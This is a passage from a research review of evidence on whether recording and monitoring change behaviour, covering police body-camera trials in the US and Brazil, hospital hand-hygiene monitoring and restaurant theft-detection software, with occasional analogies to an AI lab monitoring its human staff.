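| Activity that officers start themselves | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |

The average effect on force is small and could be zero. Results varied widely between studies, so a department might do considerably better or worse than the average. The review suggests that cameras may reduce force more where officers have little freedom over when to record. The rise in assaults that Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues reported looks less certain in the wider evidence, where the interval includes zero.

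Averaging many studies reduces random error but doesn't remove errors the studies share. Lum and colleagues judged spillover likely in many of the studies and warned that some outcomes may have been measured differently in the groups with and without cameras. If most trials underestimate the effect because officers with and without cameras work together, the average will too.

Complaints are the only outcome in the table with a statistically significant change. The review covered 12 outcomes, and if cameras affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result. The fall in complaints is probably real, since it is based on 22 studies, but its confidence interval extends almost to zero.

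Even a real fall in complaints need not mean that officers behave better. The number of complaints depends on how often officers mistreat people, how often those people complain, and how often people complain without good reason. Cain (2026), in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*, suggests that cameras may mainly discourage false or weak complaints. Suppose footage would disprove the claims in 20 of every 100 complaints. If people no longer file 17 of those 20, complaints fall by 17 percent, about the average fall in the review, even though officers behave exactly as before.

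People with good reason to complain might also stay silent if they expect the police to control the footage, or might complain more if they expect it to support them. The review offers little support for the idea that officers avoid complaints by dealing with fewer people, because officers with cameras started about as many encounters on their own initiative as those without. To find out whether conduct has improved, researchers would need to rate a random sample of encounters in both groups, including those that led to no complaint. This is difficult when one group has no cameras.

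A newer review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), does little to change the overall conclusion. It combined 18 American studies of police reforms, 10 of them on cameras. With reform, police use of force was 11 percent lower (confidence interval −25 to +5 percent) and complaints were 18 percent lower (−39 to +12 percent). Neither result was statistically significant, and both pool cameras with other reforms such as de-escalation training. For a future study, the review predicted a change in force between a 35 percent fall and a 22 percent rise.

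Force and complaints together fell by 31 percent in the two studies in which officers volunteered, both randomized camera trials, and by 8 percent in the ten studies in which participation was compulsory. The difference was not statistically significant, but a plausible reason for it is that volunteers may be more willing to turn their cameras on and change their habits. The volunteer trials are still fair tests, because chance decided which volunteers got cameras, but they provide less evidence about people who would rather not be recorded. A company worried about misconduct would probably be most interested in those people.

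### Comparing whole departments

Researchers can avoid spillover between partners by comparing whole police departments. Nobody has randomized cameras across hundreds of departments, but departments did adopt them at different times, so researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in outcomes in departments that adopt cameras with the change over the same period in departments that haven't. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without cameras. That might not be true if, for example, a department bought cameras after a scandal and introduced other reforms at the same time.

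*Body‐worn cameras, police arrests, and bureaucratic discretion* (Headley, Baker and Kang, 2025) used this method on 697 American police agencies from 2008 to 2019. After agencies adopted cameras, arrests of Black people fell by about 5.5 percent, while arrests of White people did not change significantly overall. The fall was concentrated in alcohol-related cases, where officers have a lot of freedom to decide whether to arrest someone. There was no such fall in arrests for violent and property crime, and arrests of White people for weapon offenses rose by 7.7 percent, possibly because video made those cases easier to prove.

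This pattern suggests that recording affects conduct mainly where people can choose what to do. But an arrest isn't a violation, and the study can't show whether officers made fewer unjustified arrests or became reluctant to make justified ones.

The result also depends on the data. An earlier draft, *Body-worn cameras, police arrests, and racial disparities* (Headley, Baker and Kang, 2023), covered 3,360 agencies from 2007 to 2016. It found fewer arrests in total but no change in the shares of Black and White people among those arrested. Almost three-quarters of its agencies that adopted cameras did so in 2014 or later, which left little time to observe the effects. The published version runs to 2019 but covers far fewer agencies, and either change could explain the difference in results.

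*Facilitating police reform* (Kim, 2025) examined a more serious outcome, killings by police, in 593 agencies. Killings fell after agencies adopted cameras, mainly in regions where killings had been more common. This is consistent with the Santa Catarina trial, where effects were larger in areas where police had used more force beforehand. Killings are also a useful measure because officers can't easily leave a death out of the records.

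### Making the camera more visible

If recording works by making people aware they are being watched, a more conspicuous camera should work better. *Behind the yellow sticker* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a six-month randomized trial in Miami Beach. All the officers wore cameras, but some units' cameras had bright yellow stickers and the words "VIDEO & AUDIO". Neither group had to tell people they were recording.

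Officers with the stickers used force more often, and the difference was statistically significant. The increase was greater in encounters officers started themselves than in responses to calls. Because both groups wore cameras, the trial can't show whether cameras are better than no cameras, but it does show that making people more aware of recording can backfire.

A follow-up, *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues, 2026), examined footage of all 48 recorded encounters in which officers used force. It looked for signs of fair treatment, such as letting people speak and showing them respect. Officers in the two groups treated people about equally fairly, but those with stickers had more opportunities to do so that they didn't take. The researchers think this helps explain the extra force. But they studied only encounters that ended in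 force, so they couldn't see whether officers with stickers had missed similar opportunities in encounters that ended peacefully.

The trial is also a poor test of whether reminders improve officers' conduct, because the sticker faces away from the officer wearing it. It probably reminded the public more than the officers, and some people may have found it provocative, particularly when nobody explained why the camera was there. To test the effect on officers, researchers would need a reminder that only the officer notices, such as a vibration every few minutes during recording.

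## What happens when officers choose when to record

Most of the camera trials assigned cameras to officers at random, but the officers still had to switch them on, so the results depend partly on how often they chose to record.

### How often officers record

Some of the best figures come from Milwaukee, where officers switched on their cameras for 41.5 percent of calls for service and 44.1 percent of activities they started themselves. These rates come from *To activate, or not to activate?* (Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence, 2024), which used more than a million records, each of one officer attending one event, covering 1,052 officers.

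This doesn't mean that officers broke the rules more than half the time, because many police events involve little or no contact with the public. Officers recorded traffic stops more often than other activities they started themselves, and calls about crimes against people more often than other calls. To measure rule-breaking, researchers would need to know which events the rules required officers to record.

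Activation rates can also overstate coverage. The advocacy group FWD.us cites a 2025 audit in Philadelphia that found officers switched cameras on late or off early in roughly 40 percent of vehicle stops. A simple count of activations would treat these stops as recorded, even if the footage missed the most important minutes.

Whether officers record depends partly on things their managers control. Katz and Huff (2022), in *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, studied 146,601 incidents in Phoenix and found that camera activation varied with the officer, the situation, the organization and the neighborhood. Limiting officers' choice and checking whether they had recorded had a robust effect on activation. *High-Stakes Administrative Discretion*, a study of a single department, compared officers' demographics, attitudes and job functions, and found that job function strongly predicted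 how often they recorded.

### Why recorded encounters differ from the rest

Milwaukee officers were also more likely to record events that ended in a citation, detention or arrest. Recorded events are therefore not a fair sample of police work, and comparing them with unrecorded ones can be badly misleading.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 encounters turn violent, and that cameras have no effect on this. Officers record 80 percent of the violent encounters, because they can tell when violence is likely, and 40 percent of the calm ones. They record 440 encounters, or 44 percent, which is close to the Milwaukee rate. Of the recorded encounters, 18 percent are violent, compared with under 4 percent of the unrecorded ones, so recording would appear to make violence about five times as likely.

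*A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation* (Huff, Katz and Hedberg, 2020) reports on a trial of 436 Phoenix officers, whose choices about when to record could have skewed the results. Incidents with an active camera were more likely to involve force or an arrest and less likely to lead to a complaint. The study used the random assignment of cameras to isolate differences in recording that officers didn't choose, a method called instrumental variable analysis. This method assumes that being assigned a camera affects an encounter only by causing officers to record it.

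Being assigned a camera was unrelated to arrests or complaints. If recording caused more arrests, officers with cameras should have made more arrests overall, unless they recorded too rarely for the difference to show. The link between recording and arrests may therefore largely reflect which incidents officers chose to record.

*Exploring the Potential for Body-Worn Cameras to Reduce Violence in Police–Citizen Encounters*, by White, Gaub and Todak, cites an optimistic estimate from Phoenix that most complaints would disappear if officers always recorded when they should. The same doubt applies here, because the estimate assumes that cameras would have the same effect on the incidents officers now leave unrecorded as on those they record.

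### Ten trials with different levels of control

The best-known evidence on selective activation comes from the ten trials that, on average, found no effect on force. In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) reanalyzed these trials according to whether officers had followed the recording rules. The trials covered 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts, with cameras assigned to shifts at random. On shifts with cameras, officers were supposed to record every encounter with the public and tell people they were being recorded.

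The researchers sorted the sites using accounts from police departments, daily logs and camera data. They counted a shift with a camera but no footage as a breach, since an officer would almost certainly have met someone. They also counted a shift that was meant to be without cameras but produced at least a minute of footage.

At three sites, officers followed the rules, and force was 37 percent lower on shifts with cameras. At three others, officers kept cameras off on the comparison shifts but chose when to record on the camera shifts, and force was 71 percent higher on the camera shifts. Both differences were statistically significant. At the remaining four sites, officers used cameras as they liked on both kinds of shift, and force did not differ. This last result is weak evidence about cameras, because the two kinds of shift were hardly different.

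The 71 percent increase is harder to dismiss than the association in Phoenix. The comparison between camera shifts and other shifts includes force that nobody filmed, so the increase can't be explained by the fact alone that officers may switch on their cameras when a situation turns violent. Ariel and colleagues admit they don't know what caused it. They suggest that switching on a camera during a tense encounter may provoke the other person. Officers may also have reported force more fully when they had filmed it. And because the researchers measured force per arrest, a fall in arrests could have raised the rate without any more force.

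Discretion may not explain the difference between the sites. The researchers had planned to compare sites by compliance, which reduces the risk that they chose the grouping to suit the results, but they did not randomly assign which sites let officers choose. Commanders who enforce camera rules may also be stricter about force. Violence could also have lowered compliance, if officers or their commanders abandoned the recording rules when encounters became dangerous.

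The favorable result also comes from only 160 of the 2,122 officers, at three compliant sites, two of which had just 23 and 22 officers. It may be much easier to get a small team to follow a protocol, and small teams may differ in other ways too. Officers at these sites also had to announce the recording, so the 37 percent reduction can't be credited to the lack of discretion alone.

### The wider evidence on discretion and adherence

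Lum and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 2020 review, which estimated a small and uncertain overall reduction in force. They grouped studies by how much choice the department's policy gave officers (discretion) and by whether officers did what the study asked of them (adherence). These are separate measures because officers with discretion can leave the camera off without breaking the policy, and officers under a strict policy can ignore it.

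| Studies grouped by | Studies | Average change in force with cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High discretion | 8 | +22.1% | −4.0% to +55.4% |
| Moderate discretion | 2 | −59.2% | −84.2% to +5.7% |
| Low or no discretion | 12 | −15.8% | −30.7% to +2.3% |
| High adherence | 5 | −29.2% | −46.4% to −6.5% |
| Low adherence | 10 | +20.1% | −1.4% to +46.2% |
| Adherence unclear | 11 | −17.1% | −32.8% to +2.2% |

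Results were more favorable where officers had less discretion (p = .025 for the trend). But the interval for low discretion includes zero, so the trend is not proof that restrictive policies reduce force. The largest reduction was at moderate discretion, which doesn't fit a simple pattern, though it comes from only two studies. The evidence for adherence is somewhat stronger. Its three groups differed to a statistically significant degree (p = .003), and high adherence is the only row in the table whose interval excludes zero.

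The review includes Ariel and colleagues' ten sites, so these results don't independently confirm their findings. Seven of those sites gave officers discretion in practice, so they may account for most of the eight high-discretion studies. When Lum and colleagues reran the overall analysis without the ten sites, the average reduction in force almost doubled, to 12.8 percent, but still wasn't statistically significant.

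The review also made about 30 comparisons of this kind, across several study features and four main outcomes. Chance alone would probably make one or two of them statistically significant. Lum and colleagues argue that the discretion result is more credible because discretion was unrelated to complaints, arrests and assaults, which they had no theoretical reason to expect it to affect. But they warn that the adherence result could reflect how researchers reported their studies rather than a real difference in the cameras' effects.

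Both comparisons suggest a causal effect but don't establish one, because neither discretion nor adherence was randomized. A violent encounter can itself affect whether an officer switches on a camera.

Officers in Washington seem to have recorded nearly all the calls they should have, yet the city's large trial found no detectable effect on officers' use of force. High adherence evidently doesn't guarantee a reduction, though limiting discretion may still help in other departments.

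### Cameras that start when an officer draws a weapon

Some departments have taken part of the choice away from officers by installing a sensor that starts the camera when an officer draws a weapon. *Hands Off* (Moreno, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, compared police departments that adopted the sensor at different times. Use of force fell by 36 to 44 percent after adoption, while conventional cameras had no significant effect. Arrests didn't change, which suggests that officers weren't simply avoiding work.

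Departments with the sensor also uploaded 52 to 95 percent more videos per encounter, which Moreno takes as evidence that the sensor made officers comply with recording rules. But the sensor alone could hardly produce so many extra videos. At Milwaukee's activation rate of about 44 videos per 100 encounters, a 52 percent increase would mean 23 more videos per 100 encounters. Police use force in under 2 percent of encounters, according to research cited by White and colleagues, and probably don't draw weapons often enough to account for the difference.

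Officers may have started recording earlier because they knew the sensor would switch on the camera anyway. Or departments may have introduced stricter rules or new cameras along with the sensor, and the fall in use of force might have little to do with automatic activation. Because departments chose when to adopt the sensor, the study can't easily rule this out. The result is promising, but it needs replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

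### Rio de Janeiro, where officers left cameras off

An experiment in Rio de Janeiro tried to remove officers' discretion with a rule rather than a sensor. Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023, *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*) assigned cameras to police shifts in Rocinha, a favela of about 120,000 people, for a year from December 2015. They compared 7,647 shifts with cameras and 3,739 without. Some units had to record whenever they dealt with the public, and others had to record their entire shifts. The researchers expected officers to find it harder to refuse under the full-shift rule.

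Officers still refused to record whole shifts. They were very uncomfortable with it, efforts to improve compliance failed, and the researchers dropped the requirement in July 2016. Across the experiment, officers failed to record about half of the incidents they registered while assigned a camera, and the average camera recorded for only 1.4 minutes per hour. The requirement failed because officers could still turn the cameras off and local supervisors did little to enforce it. In surveys, 80 percent of officers said they knew they could be punished for not using their cameras, but only 9 percent had received a warning.

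The cameras still affected officers' work. Shifts with cameras were 39 percent less likely to register a stop-and-search or similar encounter. This may have been good for residents, who told the researchers that officers often slapped or threatened people. But these shifts were also 43 percent less likely to register a response to a call from the operations center, and 60 percent less likely to register help given to someone who asked for it in the street.

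Magaloni and colleagues think that officers avoided encounters so that they wouldn't have to record them. Officers may instead have done the same work but registered less of it, because registering an incident made a missing recording obvious. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure encounters that officers didn't register. A new commander also reorganized the units halfway through the experiment, which made the comparison less reliable.

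Recording could make officers withdraw from useful work or make the existing records less complete, and either would be bad for an employer. An AI lab could face the second problem if engineers who dislike a new logging system stop writing up their experiments in it. The Rio results also weaken the Phoenix analysis, which assumed that assigning a camera affects an encounter only through recording. In Rio, cameras that were mostly off still seem to have changed what officers did or registered.

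Officers who said they had injured someone with a firearm recorded less than their colleagues, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and unit. The finding is based on about 250 survey responses, and injuring someone isn't necessarily misconduct. But it is some evidence that letting officers choose when to record produces the least footage where checking matters most. Officers who had experienced more hostility from residents recorded more, probably because they expected the footage to protect them.

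Giving cameras to supervisors had the opposite effect on activity, raising the chance that a shift registered an incident from about 1 to 4 percent. Magaloni and colleagues suggest that supervisors on camera felt more pressure to make officers do their jobs. But the unit had only two supervisors, and the researchers randomized their cameras by week for about six months, so this result could easily depend on those two people.

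### Continuous recording in São Paulo

São Paulo's military police, who do the state's ordinary patrol work, introduced cameras that recorded throughout an officer's shift. The program required supervisors to review their subordinates' footage regularly. *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the rollout in the metropolitan area, where units received cameras in three waves in June 2021, February 2022 and April 2022. Every street-level officer in a unit received a camera at the same time, which limited spillover between partners.

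The study applied the difference-in-differences method to police killings, comparing precincts that had cameras with those still waiting for them. Before the program, police killed an average of 0.386 people per precinct every two months. Cameras reduced this by an estimated 0.2, a statistically significant drop of 51.8 percent. An earlier version of the evaluation, described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do Body-worn Cameras Change Police Behavior in Brazil?*, estimated the reduction at 57 percent.

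The reduction occurred entirely in precincts where killings had been more common. Killings of Black people fell by 71.8 percent, while killings of White people, which had been less frequent, didn't change significantly. Unlike officers in Rio, who seem to have withdrawn from their work, these officers recorded 12.6 percent more incidents, and arrests stayed about the same. Reports of domestic violence roughly doubled, probably because of fuller reporting, as in Santa Catarina.

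The study's figures on injuries are much less reliable. Before the program, precincts recorded fewer than half as many injuries as deaths, so police must have left many injuries out of the records.

A possible weakness of the study is that headquarters sent the first cameras to units with more killings. If some of those units were having an unusually bad period, killings would probably have fallen without cameras. Fagundes and colleagues note that headquarters announced the list about eight months ahead, so commanders couldn't have added their units in response to a sudden rise just before the cameras arrived. They also found a slight upward trend in precincts due to receive cameras, relative to the others, and argue that this makes their estimate conservative. That is right if the trend would have continued, but not if it was a temporary peak.

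The estimate is also less certain than it appears from the headline figure. When the researchers used monthly instead of two-monthly data, the reduction was 36.4 percent and wasn't statistically significant under their preferred method. But the main result changed little when they excluded areas near the boundary between units with and without cameras, so officers probably weren't just moving violent encounters across it.

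A simpler comparison by Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública (2023), a Brazilian research organization, had a similar result. Killings by on-duty officers fell by 76.2 percent between 2019 and 2022 in battalions with cameras and by 33.3 percent in battalions without them. The decline in battalions without cameras suggests that other things were also reducing killings, or that the program influenced officers who didn't yet have cameras.

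São Paulo provides the strongest evidence that continuous recording can work, but it doesn't show that continuous recording works better than recording that officers control. No unit in the evaluation had cameras that officers switched on themselves, and the cameras came with close supervision. Fagundes and colleagues say this combination may have been important, but they couldn't test it. To separate the effect of continuous recording from that of supervision, the police would have had to give some units continuous cameras and others activated ones under equally close supervision.

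### São Paulo after 2022

The program changed under Governor Tarcísio de Freitas, who took office in 2023. *A eficiência do uso de câmeras operacionais portáteis (COPs) pela Polícia Militar* (Magini, 2025), an undergraduate research report, describes budget cuts that year, followed by a tender in May 2024 for cameras that would no longer record continuously. The news outlet Brasil de Fato reported that the state planned to replace about 10,100 cameras with 12,000 that would start recording only when an officer or the control center triggered them. The control center would step in if it noticed an officer had failed to start recording. The government argued that the new system would be cheaper, according to *SL 1696* (2024), a decision of Brazil's supreme court (STF).

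Killings by on-duty officers fell by 60.7 percent from 2020 to 2022 and then rose by 153.5 percent from 2022 to 2024, according to Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* (2025). The rise returned killings to almost exactly their 2020 level.

The rise in killings started too early for the end of continuous recording to have caused it. Magini reports that killings had already increased considerably before the tender, when the police were still using continuous cameras. The police also carried out large operations on the coast in which many people died, and analysts have pointed out that officers involved in them weren't using cameras. The number of officers murdered on duty rose too, from 6 in 2022 to 14 in 2024, so confrontations may have become generally more dangerous.

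The timing suggests instead that continuous cameras couldn't keep police killings down by themselves. Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) links the rise in police killings to declining political will and weaker institutions around the cameras. If that is right, officers may have become less restrained because they no longer expected their superiors to act on what the cameras recorded.

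## Whether the effects of recording last, and what sustains them

Police killings in São Paulo began to rise again while the cameras were still recording continuously. The apparent benefits of recording can therefore disappear even if the recording continues. Many camera trials are too short to show whether this happens, and longer studies of officers in a few American cities have produced conflicting results. Studies of hospital hand washing provide more detail, because researchers can measure compliance directly and many times a day.

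### Police officers after the first months

The most optimistic result comes from Rialto, where officers in the original trial used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. In *Post-Experimental Follow-Ups*, Sutherland, Ariel and colleagues (2017) tracked the department for three more years, when cameras were in general use. They found that the initial falls in complaints and in force during arrests lasted for all four years after cameras arrived, and concluded that officers don't get used to the cameras.

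The follow-up is better evidence that the improvement lasted than that cameras sustained it, because cameras were by then in general use and there was no comparison group without them. If complaints were unusually high just before the trial, they could have returned to normal and stayed there without cameras. The police chief's other efforts could also have had lasting effects.

Milwaukee gave its officers body cameras in four phases, so during the rollout some had worn them longer than others. Peterson and Lawrence (2021), in *Do the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, used data on 1,009 officers to test whether cameras work better as a program matures or worse as officers tire of it. They found some support for each. Each additional month with a camera brought 6 percent fewer complaints, which would cut complaints by about half over a year if it continued. Use of force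 fell immediately after officers got cameras but then gradually rose, and cameras had no overall effect on it.

As the cameras became familiar, residents may have filed fewer weak complaints and officers may have reported force more fully, which could explain why complaints and force moved in different directions. The officers with the most months on camera all came from the earliest phase, so anything unusual about that group could be mistaken for an effect of time.

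In Spokane, Washington, White and colleagues randomly divided 149 patrol officers into a group that received cameras in May 2015 and a group that received them six months later. (A dozen officers didn't follow their assignment, mostly because they had tried cameras in a pilot and wanted to keep them.)

| Group and outcome | Nov 2014–Apr 2015 | May–Oct 2015 | Nov 2015–Apr 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (82 officers) | No cameras | Cameras | Cameras |
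| Uses of force per 1,000 calls | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Complaints | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Second group (67 officers) | No cameras | No cameras | Cameras |
| Uses of force per 1,000 calls | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| Complaints | 7 | 8 | 4 |

Both groups improved when they received cameras, but the first group's improvement disappeared after six months. None of the changes was statistically significant. If the first group's behavior had not changed during its year with cameras, its nine complaints would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 7 about 18 percent of the time.

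In January 2016, Spokane began requiring officers to report more kinds of force. The new rule could have raised the first group's force figures, but the second group reported less force in the same months, and it doesn't explain the rise in complaints. White and colleagues suggest that the novelty of the cameras may have worn off, or that officers may have stopped worrying about what supervisors would see.

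The second group's results favor the novelty explanation, but only slightly, because the numbers are small. Its officers had six months to hear from colleagues how supervisors used the footage, yet their reported force fell more sharply than the first group's had. If word had spread that nobody was checking, their cameras should have had less effect. The first group may also have recorded less as time went on. The researchers didn't yet have data on how often officers switched on their cameras, and the department had agreed not to discipline anyone for failing to do so during the study.

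### Hand washing under electronic monitoring

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands every time they enter or leave a patient's room. Researchers can therefore count both how often the rule applies and how often staff follow it, which is rarely possible with police use of force.

Staff who don't wash their hands are probably more often rushed or tired than dishonest. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* describes a study in which compliance fell from 43 percent at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35 percent at the end. Evidence from hand washing therefore applies better to engineers who skip routine approvals than to someone stealing model weights.

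*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the longest study of monitoring, followed 71 hospital units for up to three and a half years. More than 5,200 caregivers wore radio badges that recorded when they used a hand-sanitizer dispenser. Managers received each caregiver's compliance rate and could raise problems with that caregiver, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment*. Because units started using the badges at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of the badges from general trends.

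Dispenser use rose from 28.4 to 46 times per bed per day when units adopted the badges, an increase of 62 percent. It kept rising until the 20th month, then declined, and by the third year had returned to its first-month level. That was still well above the level before monitoring, and the researchers estimated that it would take ten years of decline to erase the whole gain. The later figures are less certain because units adopted the badges at different times over three years, and only the earliest adopters had used them long enough to provide third-year data.

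Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, as Staats and colleagues (2015) reported in an earlier summary of the study. Their dispensers still counted each use but no longer recorded who used them. Use fell to 28.4 times per bed per day, 19 percent below these units' level of 35 before the study.

The researchers think monitoring had displaced caregivers' own motivation to wash their hands, so little was left when monitoring ended. Falk and Kosfeld found a similar effect in the laboratory. But Dai acknowledged, in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, that the data couldn't show the psychology behind the fall. The nine units also weren't a random sample. A hospital that stops monitoring may be losing interest in hand hygiene generally, which could lower compliance by itself.

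A smaller British study found no such damage. *Evaluating automatic hand hygiene monitoring systems* (Tseng, He and colleagues, 2022), a review of 27 studies, reports that compliance in two units of a British hospital rose from 73 to 83 percent with electronic badges and returned to 73 percent after the hospital removed them. The British study lasted only 23 weeks, which may have been too short to weaken anyone's motivation.

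Either way, the improvement didn't outlast the monitoring. An AI company that introduces recording for a year after a security scare shouldn't expect good habits to last once the recording stops, and compliance might end up worse than before.

### Recording alone and recording with feedback

*Using high-technology to enforce low-technology safety measures* (Armellino, Hussain and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence that recording isn't enough, from a 17-bed intensive care unit at a hospital in New York State. Cameras covered every sink and sanitizer dispenser, and sensors in the doorways detected people entering or leaving. Auditors elsewhere watched the video and marked each occasion as a pass or a fail for hand hygiene.

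In the first 16 weeks, when staff received no feedback, they passed 3,933 times out of 60,542 (6.5 percent). The hospital then displayed the unit's results on electronic boards in the hallways and emailed reports to supervisors. Over the next 16 weeks, staff passed 59,627 times out of 73,080 (81.6 percent). In the 75 weeks after that, they passed 262,826 times out of 298,860 (87.9 percent).

The auditors were reviewing the video from the beginning, so recording and review alone were not enough to produce good compliance. Staff also had to see that someone was using the results.

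Feedback probably doesn't explain all of the rise, however. One of the researchers told Relias Media's *Cameras + feedback = 88% HH compliance* that staff knew about the cameras at first but weren't clear on their purpose. Many also misunderstood the rule, which required them to clean their hands before and after seeing a patient, within ten seconds. Some thought gloves were a substitute. The hospital reinforced its training when feedback began, so some of the improvement may have come from staff learning what counted as compliance. On-site observers using a looser definition had put compliance at about 60 percent.

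The study also had no comparison unit and no video from before staff knew about the cameras. It therefore shows only that compliance was very low when staff were recorded without feedback, and can't show that cameras alone had no effect.

The gain lasted with continued effort. Armellino received results twice a day and talked to the unit's leaders when compliance slipped, treating even 85 percent as a cause for concern. Compliance dipped from time to time and recovered after leaders stepped in, and the researchers concluded that monitoring had to continue, according to Healio's *Video auditing with feedback improved hand hygiene compliance among HCWs* (2012). The hospital chose not to use the video to pursue individuals. This suggests that recording can support high compliance for well over a year without individual punishment, if managers follow up with the whole team.

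*Effect of Wearing a Novel Electronic Wearable Device on Hand Hygiene Compliance* (Pires, Gayet-Ageron and colleagues, 2021), a randomized trial in Geneva, tested a different kind of feedback. The researchers gave 97 volunteers a wristband and a bottle of hand sanitizer that measured how much sanitizer they used and how long they rubbed their hands. The devices recorded silently for about a month, then began to vibrate when the wearer had used enough sanitizer or rubbed for 15 seconds. The researchers chose at random when each ward would start, so a general trend is a less likely explanation for any change.

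Staff used enough sanitizer 10.2 percent of the time when the device recorded silently and 30.5 percent of the time when it vibrated. The share who rubbed for long enough rose from 11.4 to 26.9 percent. But human observers saw no improvement in how often staff cleaned their hands when they should, probably because the device vibrated only after someone had started and so couldn't remind a person who had forgotten. The trial also shows a weakness of counting dispenser use, as Staats and colleagues did, since many uses may involve too little sanitizer.

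In some studies in the review by Tseng and colleagues, recording continued after feedback ended. In two American intensive care units, live results, door chimes and reports to managers together raised hand cleaning from 26.1 to 36.6 percent of occasions, but the rate returned to its starting level in the follow-up period. After researchers stopped giving staff feedback and reminders on two Australian wards, average compliance didn't change on one ward and fell by 9 percent on the other.

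Feedback may also need to be paired with goals. In a German study of four wards, feedback alone and goal setting alone each had a slight effect that didn't last. Together they nearly doubled hand cleaning, and the improvement persisted, although the study ran for only five months.

Occasional feedback seems to do much less. *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit where a nurse openly watched colleagues and immediately told them how they had done. Compliance was about 64 percent while the nurse watched, with or without feedback. Hidden cameras recorded 41.5 percent compliance before the program and 42 percent after it. Staff were responding to the nurse's presence, and the improvement didn't last when the nurse was absent. An AI lab that measured compliance through announced inspections could similarly overestimate it.

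### Three reasons an effect can fade

The effects of recording may fade because people get used to the recorder and stop noticing it (habituation). They may also fade because people learn that nobody reviews the record, as in the learning model of decay, or because managers gradually stop acting on violations, so that the true risk of consequences falls. These causes call for different remedies, so a company needs to know which one is responsible.

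The Geneva trial provides some of the best evidence of habituation. Compliance fell from 73.5 percent in the first month to 56.6 percent in the last. Observers continued to watch every participant at least once a month, so a reduction in monitoring can't easily explain the fall. Pires and colleagues think that staff behaved unusually well at first and then got used to the observers, but staff might also have learned that a poor result had no consequences.

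If habituation is the cause, a break from monitoring should restore some of the effect. In Geneva, compliance was 63.4 percent when observers returned after a break, higher than in the last month of the main study. Becker's ASC, a trade publication for surgery centers, describes a similar pattern in a Toronto rehabilitation unit. Dispenser use rose when monitoring began and declined as it continued, and the decline ended when a new monitoring period started. Habituation would explain this, but staff might also have taken the new period as a sign that managers were interested again.

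There is less direct evidence that people learn when nobody is reviewing the record. For *Infection control at an urban hospital in Manila, Philippines*, Mitchell, Barker and colleagues (2017) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a hospital that monitored hand washing by video. Infection-control nurses frequently reviewed the footage, but several doctors and nurses believed that this rarely or never happened. One doctor said of colleagues that "they think they can get away with it". People can evidently be wrong about whether anyone reviews the footage if they never see the results. But the interviews took place at one time, so they can't show whether this belief had reduced compliance.

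Slackening enforcement is a plausible explanation for the decline that Staats and colleagues found. Staff would probably have begun getting used to the badges, and learning that nobody checked, soon after the badges arrived, yet dispenser use rose for 20 months. Managers may have followed up actively at first and then moved on to other problems. The researchers warned managers not to "monitor and forget". But they worked from the badge company's data and didn't visit the hospitals, so they couldn't check whether managers had done less.

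The police studies can't separate these causes either. The gradual rise in force in Milwaukee fits all three, and so does the first group's relapse in Spokane, though the Spokane study gives a weak hint in favor of novelty. The reductions in Rialto didn't fade, so they can't show what causes fading. What happened in São Paulo fits slackening enforcement best, but it has other possible explanations.

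To distinguish the causes, an AI lab could record how many logs its reviewers examined each month and what managers did about the problems reviewers found. It could also ask staff anonymously how likely they thought it was that someone would notice a skipped approval, and measure violations by auditing a random sample of work. If managers followed up less before violations rose, weaker enforcement would be the most likely cause. If follow-up stayed constant but staff came to think they were less likely to be caught, the lab should publicize what its reviewers were finding. If neither changed and violations still rose, habituation would be the leading explanation, and new reminders might help.

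## Field studies of monitoring in other workplaces

Police officers and nurses often break rules because they are rushed or under stress. An engineer who skips an approval or a waiter who pockets a customer's cash usually has more time to think. Studies of ordinary workplaces can therefore be more informative about people who break rules for gain or convenience. Some of these studies also measured what employees did instead of breaking the rules, which the camera trials rarely could.

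### Restaurant servers who stole less

Restaurant servers can steal by altering the record of a sale after the customer has paid. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) used data from 392 American restaurants in five chains to study software that looks for signs of this theft. The restaurants' computers already recorded every order and payment. The software examined those records and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers behind the most blatant cases. It therefore raised the review rate without changing coverage.

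The vendor also ran the software on older records, so the researchers could measure theft the same way before and after each restaurant adopted it. This avoids the usual problem that violations seem to rise when detection improves. Restaurants adopted the software at different times, depending mostly on the vendor's installation schedule, so the researchers could use the difference-in-differences method.

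Detected theft fell by about 22 percent, or $23 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by much more, $2,975 a week, or about 7 percent. Servers may have been stealing much more than the software could detect, in which case revenue rose partly because they stopped. They may also have made up for lost income by working harder for tips. Tips on card payments rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8 percent, which is some evidence of better service. The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) also considers whether servers worked harder because the workplace seemed fairer, or because they thought managers were watching everything more closely.

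The software counted only certain kinds of theft, so servers could have switched to others. But if they had simply switched, revenue probably wouldn't have risen.

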